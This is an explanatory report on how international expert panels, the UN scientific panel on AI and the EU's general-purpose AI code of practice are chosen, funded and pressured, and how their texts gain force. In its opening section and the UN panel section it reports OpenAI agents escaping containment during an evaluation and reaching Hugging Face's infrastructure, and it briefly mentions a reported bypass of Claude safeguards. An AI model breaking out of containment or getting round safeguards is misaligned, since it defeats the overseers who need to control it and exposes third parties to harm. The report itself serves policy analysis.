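# Expert panels, political pressure and the making of an international AI safety code

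## What an expert-written safety code is and how it gains force

An AI safety code is a set of measures that companies agree to follow to prevent the AI systems they build from causing serious harm. Since 2023, governments and international organisations have asked scientists and other specialists to help with such rules. Some assess the evidence on risk, and others draft the rules. These specialists cannot make a company or a state obey, so what they write changes what companies do only if people with that power adopt it.

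Most of the rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to do many kinds of task) at or near the highest capability of their time. A frontier model from 2024 is ordinary in 2026, so a code that listed models by name would soon cover the wrong ones. The harms at issue include help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that act outside human control. A concrete example of a system acting outside human control dates from July 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet"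 of a path to losing control.

### The instruments and who writes them

An expert panel is a group whose members are chosen for their expertise and do not represent governments or take voting instructions from them. Such a panel may produce a scientific assessment, which reports what researchers know and how certain they are but does not recommend policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, states resolved to support further editions of one such assessment, an international report on AI risk. The UK government says the report is meant to give policymakers in different countries a shared, science-based understanding of the dangers. A panel that writes the rules themselves is a drafting panel.

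A code of practice is a written set of measures that developers agree to follow. It is voluntary unless a law gives it force. Companies sometimes write their own codes, alone or with officials. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that independent experts prepared the European Union's code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory is a state or company that has formally accepted a code or declaration.

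Technical standards are narrower. They are detailed specifications written by committees at standards bodies, for instance of how an AI agent should prove its identity or what records it must leave behind. The security group of one such body, the UN's International Telecommunication Union, has gone from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year. As Biometric Update points out, a standard leaves open who must apply it, who inspects and what the penalty is for failure; governments make those decisions.

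In a declaration, leaders or ministers state shared aims, usually in words their officials have negotiated. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024, Australian government copy), for example, the leaders "affirm our common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue on AI. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to bind themselves. But a declaration can still be binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have acquired binding force as customary law.

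A treaty, in the United Nations' general sense of the word, is a written agreement, governed by international law, between states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, that is intended to create legal rights and duties. A company cannot be a party to such a treaty, so a treaty on AI would reach developers mainly through the national laws that carried it out. Diplomats normally negotiate treaties, but experts can draft them. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal specialists, drafted the 1969 Vienna Convention, which lays down the rules for treaties themselves. According to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, it did not enter into force until January 1980. Such delays arise because adopting a treaty only fixes its wording, and a state becomes bound when it consents separately, most often by ratification.

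### Five steps from expertise to conduct

Turning expert knowledge into developer practice takes five steps: someone appoints a panel, the panel agrees on a text, governments endorse it, a law or a market gives it force, and someone checks compliance. The steps do not always happen in this order, and some codes skip one. Any step can fail even if the earlier work was good.

Appointing a panel is largely about earning trust. If all the members come from a few rich countries, or hold shares in the industry, opponents have a reason to dismiss the code without reading it. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators that supports a UN convention on AI, has already raised a related complaint. It argues that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models, and that other countries are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure without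 any say over how developers design or release it.

Parties often have to make a text less precise to agree on it. At Seoul, AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But nobody had agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. The strongest promise in the document therefore depended on a term that each company would define for itself.

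Governments can decline to endorse even a mild text. At the end of a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, India and Germany, signed its declaration. The United States and Britain did not, as the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz reported in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit against regulation that could hold back the technology. Both countries had joined the Seoul Declaration nine months earlier, and both had changed government since then.

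A text gains legal force when a statute requires companies to follow it or a regulator accepts it as proof of compliance. It gains commercial force when customers, insurers or investors avoid companies that ignore it. Many texts gain neither. After Canada joined a non-binding declaration on AI safety in November 2026, the law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau said that he had nothing against its content but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Studies of how companies behave after signature can test this claim.

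The last step is checking, where the usual difficulty is access. Independent evaluators, meaning people the developer does not control, can test a model only if the developer gives them access to it. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

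### Decision-makers and the pressure on them

In this report, a decision-maker is anyone who can advance or block a safety code: a head of government, a legislator, a regulator or the chief of a company. A head of government can endorse a code quickly, but in most democracies needs legislators to make it law. Company chiefs can put a code into practice without any law, and can drop it just as easily.

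Governments can also take action against a developer without a common code. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models after a reported bypass of their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days. According to Biometric Update, the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. A code could settle some of those questions in advance.

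Pressure is whatever makes it harder for a decision-maker to act, or to do nothing. It includes public opinion, lobbying, expert warnings, accidents and rivalry between states, and it can work for a code or against one. In Britain in November 2026, an expert warning coincided with a cyberattack. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" of this. The previous week a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. On 30 November, in an announcement published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for international agreement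 on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. The attack had this political effect while investigators were still working on it, and according to the announcement its speed and nature only suggested the use of AI tools.

Rivalry has mostly worked against international agreement. President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and has dismissed international guardrails, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Yet rivals also have a reason to agree on some measures. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from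 US-China AI safety talks*, gave this as a reason for a US-China hotline.

Accidents may matter most. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious. This is a conjecture about AI, and a frightened government might instead speed up its own AI development or shut out foreign models.

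### What "globally recognised" means

The term "globally recognised safety code" has no legal definition, but a workable one has three tests: the leading AI states accept the code, the leading developers accept it, and someone checks that they keep to it. The first test depends on the United States and China, because most frontier developers are based in one or the other. Without those two countries, a code would not cover most frontier models, even if every other state accepted it. The second test is separate because a government's signature does not by itself change what a company does. The third distinguishes a code in use from a statement of good intentions, and it requires an outsider with access, skill and money. The Associated Press puts the budget of the American counterpart to Britain's institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure.

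These three tests measure a code's reach but not its fairness. A code could pass all of them even if countries that use AI but don't develop it had no say in it.

No AI code passes all three in December 2026. The Seoul commitments did best with developers, but they are voluntary. Their first 16 signatories included the largest American firms and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, but the United States and China did not join them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither country is among the signatories listed in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

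Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the White House's accord with six American companies as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China is not part of the accord. Trump said in November that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. On 1 December EU ministers were still calling for work on a global agreement to begin, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

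### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence help show when an expert text changes conduct. The first is written records: mandates, membership lists, successive drafts and lists of signatories. They show who sat on a panel and what its members agreed, but they contain only what the participants chose to write down. In November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI) that no written statement from the talks included this, so someone working from the documents alone would miss it.

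Theory can explain why a government might follow or ignore experts, so researchers can use it to decide what to look for. But a theory with enough adjustable assumptions can explain any outcome once the outcome is known, and two rival theories often fit the same case.

In an experiment, researchers give an expert's advice to some lawmakers, chosen at random, and compare their answers with those of lawmakers who didn't receive it. No other method isolates the effect of the advice so well. But politicians face no consequences for what they tell a researcher, so their answers may not predict how they vote when party leaders and lobbyists are watching. Surveys can reach many more people and cover more questions, but what people say they think may differ from what they do, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

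In historical cases, such as the rules for genetic engineering, the protection of the ozone layer and the control of nuclear technology, we can see the whole chain, down to whether anyone complied. But there are few such cases, and anyone who picks one already knows how it ended. They also differ from AI and from one another in many ways at once, including how many firms made the product, what a substitute cost and how easily an inspector could see a violation.

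Events from 2024 to 2026 concern AI itself, so using them as evidence requires no analogy. But they are recent and unfinished, and early accounts of them conflict. When Canada signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed five other countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's list, published the day after the signing, has eight other countries and nine companies.

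## How international AI expert panels are chosen and what they may say

Before the UN's scientific panel on AI had any members, governments had settled most of what it may do. The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the four-page resolution of 26 August 2025 that founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel). The idea came from an earlier group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. According to Leila Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington, its members spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion lacked a common basis in fact. Unlike the Advisory Body, the Panel may not recommend policy.

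### How the UN chose 40 experts

Under the resolution, the Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General issues an open call and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The Secretary-General must weigh expertise, gender, geography and countries' levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

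States fought over that selection procedure. One draft of the resolution provided for an independent appointment committee. The next gave states a larger part in the choice, which the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2025) called a clear regression. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted more say over nominations and a loose channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final text lets states help choose the members but gives them no say in what the members write.

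The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the culture and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres announced his list of 40 people on 4 February 2026. They came from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026). The resolution required him to publish the selection criteria, but not the reasons for preferring one candidate to another.

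The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but on 12 February the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members recorded no vote. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

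According to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies open to influence by authoritarian regimes, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The Panel had not yet met, so she cannot have been objecting to its findings. Her main objection was to the UN doing this work, so choosing different members would probably not have satisfied her.

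Ukraine's delegate, by contrast, had "serious reservations" about only one candidate, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian nominee and managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39. It abstained and said that it supported the Panel.

Both American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are academics, but nationality is only a loose guide to where members work. On the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page, eight of the 40 list an American university among their affiliations, including members who count as Iranian, Latvian and Senegalese. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most the resolution allows. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). Oweke points out that this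 is hard to reconcile with the one thing nearly all the negotiators agreed on, that the Panel should be free of influence from such companies. None of the 40 lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the Panel may write

The Panel's task is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does not run its own tests, and the resolution does not give it access to developers' models. Each year it must give the Assembly one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can also issue shorter thematic briefs. The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting set up by the same resolution for governments, companies and other groups. Like the Panel, the Dialogue has no power to regulate.

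The mandate excludes military AI, so the Panel may not study the one specific point that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in November 2026, that humans must take part in military decisions.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The UN had announced an annual report for July, but on 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) instead released what it called a preliminary report. The panel produced it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second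 Dialogue, in New York in May, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

The preliminary report's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. No government approved the text, and a disclaimer states that it is not the view of the United Nations. The report represents a "broad consensus" of the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point.

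In places the members come close to recommending policy, which they are forbidden to do. They write that a balanced approach would combine binding law with voluntary commitments and technical standards. They call sustained talks between frontier developers, states and scientists "critical", and a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. This suggests a larger role for the UN, which appointed the members. A reader in Washington would be unlikely to take it as neutral description, because less than five months earlier the United States had objected to the UN having any such role.

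The ban on prescription also applies less strictly to people than to texts. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release of 1 July, co-chair Ressa said that humanity will miss the gains AI promises if the world stays on its present course, and that the risks "to our species" are too high. Few readers will distinguish this opinion from the Panel's findings.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that such a mandate can be "strictly scientific", because someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He thinks the Panel favoured spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, and that this would make them more dependent on the same few companies whose power worries the members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), at Umeå University in Sweden, see a different bias. In *The UN Scientific Panel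 on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they argue that the members gave too much room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. Both complaints could be true, but they are hard to test because the Panel has not explained how it selected and ranked its topics.

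The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The brief, released as an "advance unedited version", dealt with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), states that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. The members were careful neither to predict a severe loss of control nor to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. The press release is less carefully worded, stating that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

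Two months from incident to assessment is fast for an international body, but thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke had noted in June. For a government deciding what to do about AI agents this autumn, a quick brief was probably still more useful than a thorough one in 2028.

### Money, interests and disagreements

Members receive no pay, according to *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. That may make it harder to recruit scientists from poorer countries, whose institutions have fewer resources to spare. The resolution directed the Secretary-General to find staff within existing budgets and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The Panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder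 whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel doesn't disclose amounts or conditions, but add that this is not evidence that anyone has captured it.

Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, and members must continue to do so. As UN "experts on mission", members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish what they disclose, and Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in or alongside the report. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' forms, while the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews its experts' forms in confidence. The Umeå group wants the declarations made public, along with rules on when a member must step aside. One of the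 group's members, Virginia Dignum, supported creating the Panel and sat on the Advisory Body that proposed it.

The resolution also contains no rules for handling disagreement. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking what threshold counted as consensus. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreement as well as agreement, but a reader of the preliminary report cannot tell whether three members doubted a finding or 15 did.

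UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, and Oweke reports that states were unwilling to give the secretariat's work to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office still coordinates the work. The Panel's one protection is that the staff who help with drafting answer to its members on content and to the separate United Nations University on administration.

### The International AI Safety Report

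The assessment now called the *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and states agreed at Seoul in 2024 to continue it. It works quite differently from the UN Panel. A single chair, Bengio, selects the writers, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which came out in February 2026.

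Governments take part through an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations each nominated a member to give technical feedback on drafts. Members could not veto any sentence, and nominating a member did not mean endorsing any policy. The writers cover the risks of general-purpose AI but not its benefits, so their subject is narrower than the UN's.

The nominating governments for 2026 include China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States had declined to back this edition after backing the previous one. American researchers still contributed, because the chair invites individuals. This is a strength of the design, since the report loses some political weight but almost no expertise when a government withdraws.

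### Experts who draft and governments that adopt

Two older groups of experts had a different job. They drafted principles for governments to adopt as their own.

In 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assembled a group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They met for a few months and proposed principles for trustworthy AI, including that systems should be robust and the people who run them accountable. Diplomats then turned the proposals into a formal recommendation, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019, including the United States under the first Trump administration. China is not an OECD member, but a month later it joined the other G20 countries in endorsing principles drawn from the OECD text.

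UNESCO kept expert drafting and government negotiation further apart. In 2020 the director-general appointed 24 experts, who wrote a first draft of a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Government representatives negotiated changes to the draft in 2021, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the result that November. The United States had left the organisation at the end of 2018 and had no part in the decision.

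Both texts could recommend policy because governments had final say over their content. They also have the support of far more states than any later text on frontier models. But neither is binding, and neither contains a threshold or test that a developer could clearly fail. It is easier to get 193 states to agree on a principle such as accountability than on a rule about when to stop training a model.

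### Standards committees and the Singapore Consensus

Standards committees write the kind of detail that the OECD and UNESCO texts lack. In Europe the main one for AI is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that coordinate European standards. It is preparing standards that companies will be able to use to show they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems. National standards bodies send the experts, who draft by consensus. Consensus here means that no important party maintains its opposition on a point of substance, so it does not require unanimity. The national bodies then vote on the finished draft.

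Most of the experts have employers with an interest in the outcome. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 committee members it examined worked for companies or consultancies. Countries cast the votes, but whoever writes the draft has a good deal of influence over what they vote on. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for two years, which few charities can do. One argument for the arrangement is that engineers who build these systems know which requirements can be measured.

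The *Singapore Consensus*, first published in May 2025, had no formal appointing authority. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore that April and agreed on priorities for AI safety research, including how to assess a system's risks and how to keep control of it after release. They came from American and Chinese institutions and several leading developers. The researchers convened themselves, though Singapore's government hosted the meeting, and only the participants had to approve the text. They could recommend what they liked, but they confined themselves to research that rivals could share and did not say what developers must do.

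The table sets the designs side by side.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who approves the text | May it recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | UN budgets, three governments and a private fund; members work unpaid | The Panel | No |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair selects writers; governments nominate advisers | Britain provides the secretariat | The chair and writers | No |
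| OECD expert group (2018–19) | OECD | OECD, and participants' employers | Member governments | Yes |
| UNESCO expert group (2020–21) | Director-general | UNESCO | Member governments | Yes |
| CEN-CENELEC committee | National standards bodies | Mostly the experts' employers | National standards bodies, by vote | Yes, as technical requirements |
| Singapore Consensus | Organisers invite participants | Organisers and the host government | The participants | Yes, on research only |

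Independent experts wrote the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, but they were drafting rules for companies under an existing law, so they don't fit exactly into any of these rows.

### Independence or government ownership

Oweke describes a dilemma common to all such panels. If governments are too closely involved, the science loses credibility, and if they have no part in it, policymakers ignore it. The climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line, leans towards government involvement, while the UN's AI Panel leans towards independence from them.

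The September brief is a good argument for independence. It concerned an American company, and the American government had voted against the Panel. If the text had needed every government's consent, the United States could have delayed it until it was no longer useful, or bargained over the wording. China could do the same with a brief on a Chinese developer. AI also changes too fast for the climate panel's timetable of six or seven years for a full assessment. Every frontier model discussed in an AI assessment that took that long would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

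Supporters of government ownership can reply that ministers are free to ignore an independent report, but will find it awkward to call a sentence in a summary alarmist if they approved it a year earlier. Developing countries have a further reason to want a say, because most leading AI research happens in a few rich countries and in China. A panel of individuals may reflect those countries' priorities however carefully the UN balances its members' nationalities.

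So far, the argument for keeping a scientific assessment independent looks stronger. The United States rejected the Panel before it had written anything, and its objections would have remained even if governments could veto the text. A safety code differs because states must accept it before it counts as recognised. But they can do so after the experts have finished a draft, as they did at UNESCO, and the scientific assessment can stay a separate document that no government edits.

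The Panel is also less independent than its label suggests. Governments influence who sits on it and make up most of its named donors. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in 2027, while the current members are still serving. This gives members some reason to avoid offending the states that will decide on the Panel's renewal.

### The same people on several panels

Bengio is the clearest case of overlap. He co-chairs the UN Panel, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was one of the chairs who drafted the European Union's code, and was a lead author of the *Singapore Consensus*. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that works on safer AI systems.

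The overlap shows in the texts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* when it sets out the evidence dilemma, when it says that AI capabilities continue to progress, and when it says that the existing instruments for governing AI are fragmented and insufficient. Its reference list includes the report twice, as separate entries. These citations are proper because the report is the largest review of its kind and the Panel's job is to synthesise existing work. But a government that reads both documents should not treat their agreement on these points as independent confirmation.

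The same names recur for good reasons. Few scientists have both Bengio's standing in the field and the willingness to spend years on committees, and someone who knows what one panel has already established can save the next one months. He can choose his colleagues on the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives him much more control there than on the UN Panel, where he is one of 40 members and has no say in who the others are. But critics need to discredit only one person to cast doubt on four documents. The UN Panel could easily reduce that risk by publishing its members' declarations and having a co-chair step aside when the Panel weighs a report that he led. It has not published any such rule.

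## How thirteen experts wrote the European Union's code for general-purpose AI

The thirteen experts who wrote the European Union's code of practice had about nine months to do it. Unlike the UN Panel, which may not recommend policy, they had to write rules. They published three drafts before the final text. The second and third included notes on what they had changed and which objections they were answering, and these notes show where outside pressure altered the rules.

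### A law that left the details open

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55 applies to the companies, called providers, that put general-purpose models "with systemic risk" on the market. These models are roughly what other texts call frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In July 2025, examples included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 lists these duties in four short points and gives little detail on how to fulfil them.

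Article 56 leaves that to codes of practice. It requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate such codes. The deadline for having one ready was 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Nobody has to sign a code, but a company that doesn't must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), calls this a "comply or explain" mechanism.

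Legislators settled on a code because they could not agree on the rules. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, an August 2024 opinion article by Kai Zenner and Kutterer, describes the dispute. Zenner works for a German member of the European Parliament and took part in the technical negotiations. France, Germany and Italy feared that early regulation of the underlying models would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Parliament, worried about market concentration and fundamental rights, wanted a full legal framework. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, suggested a code as a way out. The Act therefore contains the duties, but how demanding they would be in practice depended on whoever wrote the code.

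### The AI Office picks the authors

Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to help draft the code, and mentions independent experts only among those who may support the work. The AI Office still chose independent experts to write it. According to Zenner and Kutterer, the office was drawing on experience with the EU's code against disinformation. Many auditors thought companies had promised too little in the first version of that code, from 2018. The Commission then pressed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and pushed the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair.

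For the AI code, the Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs from experts who had expressed interest. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote, lists the criteria for their selection as expertise, experience and independence, with diversity of gender and geography. Five weeks later, their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added that independence included "absence of financial interests". That is stricter than the UN's rule, which only requires members to disclose their interests.

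The thirteen experts worked in four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing systemic risks, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce them. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies should govern these risks internally. The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, lists the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the last three groups as its authors.

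No government voted on the thirteen, so their appointment avoided the kind of dispute that the UN's list caused. But the AI Office picked the experts, gave them legal advice and organisational support, and afterwards helped to judge whether their code was adequate. A critic could fairly say that the Office was assessing its own work. The Office also has to enforce the Act, though, which gives it a reason to want a text that it can use.

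The drafts also drew on the scientific report that Bengio chairs. The second draft listed several considerations for choosing systemic risks, including whether major international documents already recognised them, and the report's interim version was among the examples. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes two definitions from the report's 2025 edition.

### Nine months and three drafts

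A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. On 30 September nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online. They came from model developers, companies that build products on those models, rights holders, universities and civil society. Public bodies from around the world attended as observers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that each working group was to meet three times to discuss the drafts.

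The first draft came out on 14 November, about six weeks after the opening meeting. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 written submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. Participants sent 336 submissions on it. The Commission expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it appeared on 11 March. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply.

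Taking part in this process did not guarantee much influence on it. The drafters had three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft and publication of the second. They warned in the second draft that if a passage was unchanged, they "simply may not have addressed" it yet. With so little time, a point made in person to the chairs probably counts for more than one of 354 written submissions, so it matters who got to meet them.

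### What the safety chapter requires

The final chapter has ten commitments. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company will manage systemic risks and what level of risk it will not accept. For each model, the company identifies the risks, investigates them with tests and other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It then compares the results with the limits in its framework. If a risk is too high, the company has to reduce it before going ahead.

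The company must also put safeguards on the model and protect its weights, the numbers produced by training, since anyone who steals them can run the model. It sends the AI Office a report on each model with the test results and its reasons for release. Other commitments cover who in the company is responsible for these risks, what records it keeps and how it reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days if it is involved in serious damage to property or the environment.

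Under the code, each company still sets its own limit for acceptable risk, which was also a weakness of the Seoul commitments. In the second draft, the drafters had wanted limits "on a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible. The code does improve on Seoul by requiring a company to explain its limits to a regulator. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, call the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and say it may influence expectations elsewhere.

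### External evaluation in four versions

Article 55 requires companies to test their models but does not require them to involve outsiders. The drafters added the requirement to involve outsiders and rewrote it in every round.

The first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and other outside evaluators. It contained no explicit exceptions and did not define "sufficient". Below the clause, the drafters listed unanswered questions about when such testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, who would count as a suitable evaluator, and how the code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

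The second draft made the duty more precise and narrower. A company would need outside assessors for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

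The accompanying note describes the pressure behind these changes. Providers had argued that there were too few good evaluators and that the clause could become a system of prior approval, in which no model could reach the market without an outsider's consent. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory. The drafters tried to ease the fear of prior approval. A company could reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement, and the report containing them was not due until the model went on the market.

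In the third draft, the drafters reversed the clause, making outside assessment the rule for every systemic risk that a company identified. The main exception was for a model that was "similarly safe" to, or safer than, one already on the market. To qualify, the new model had to score no higher than the old one on benchmarks (standard tests) of relevant capabilities, have no additional capabilities, and create no foreseeable new kinds of systemic risk. In return, companies had until November 2025 to find an assessor and could turn down anyone who would not protect their trade secrets, even if that left them with no assessor.

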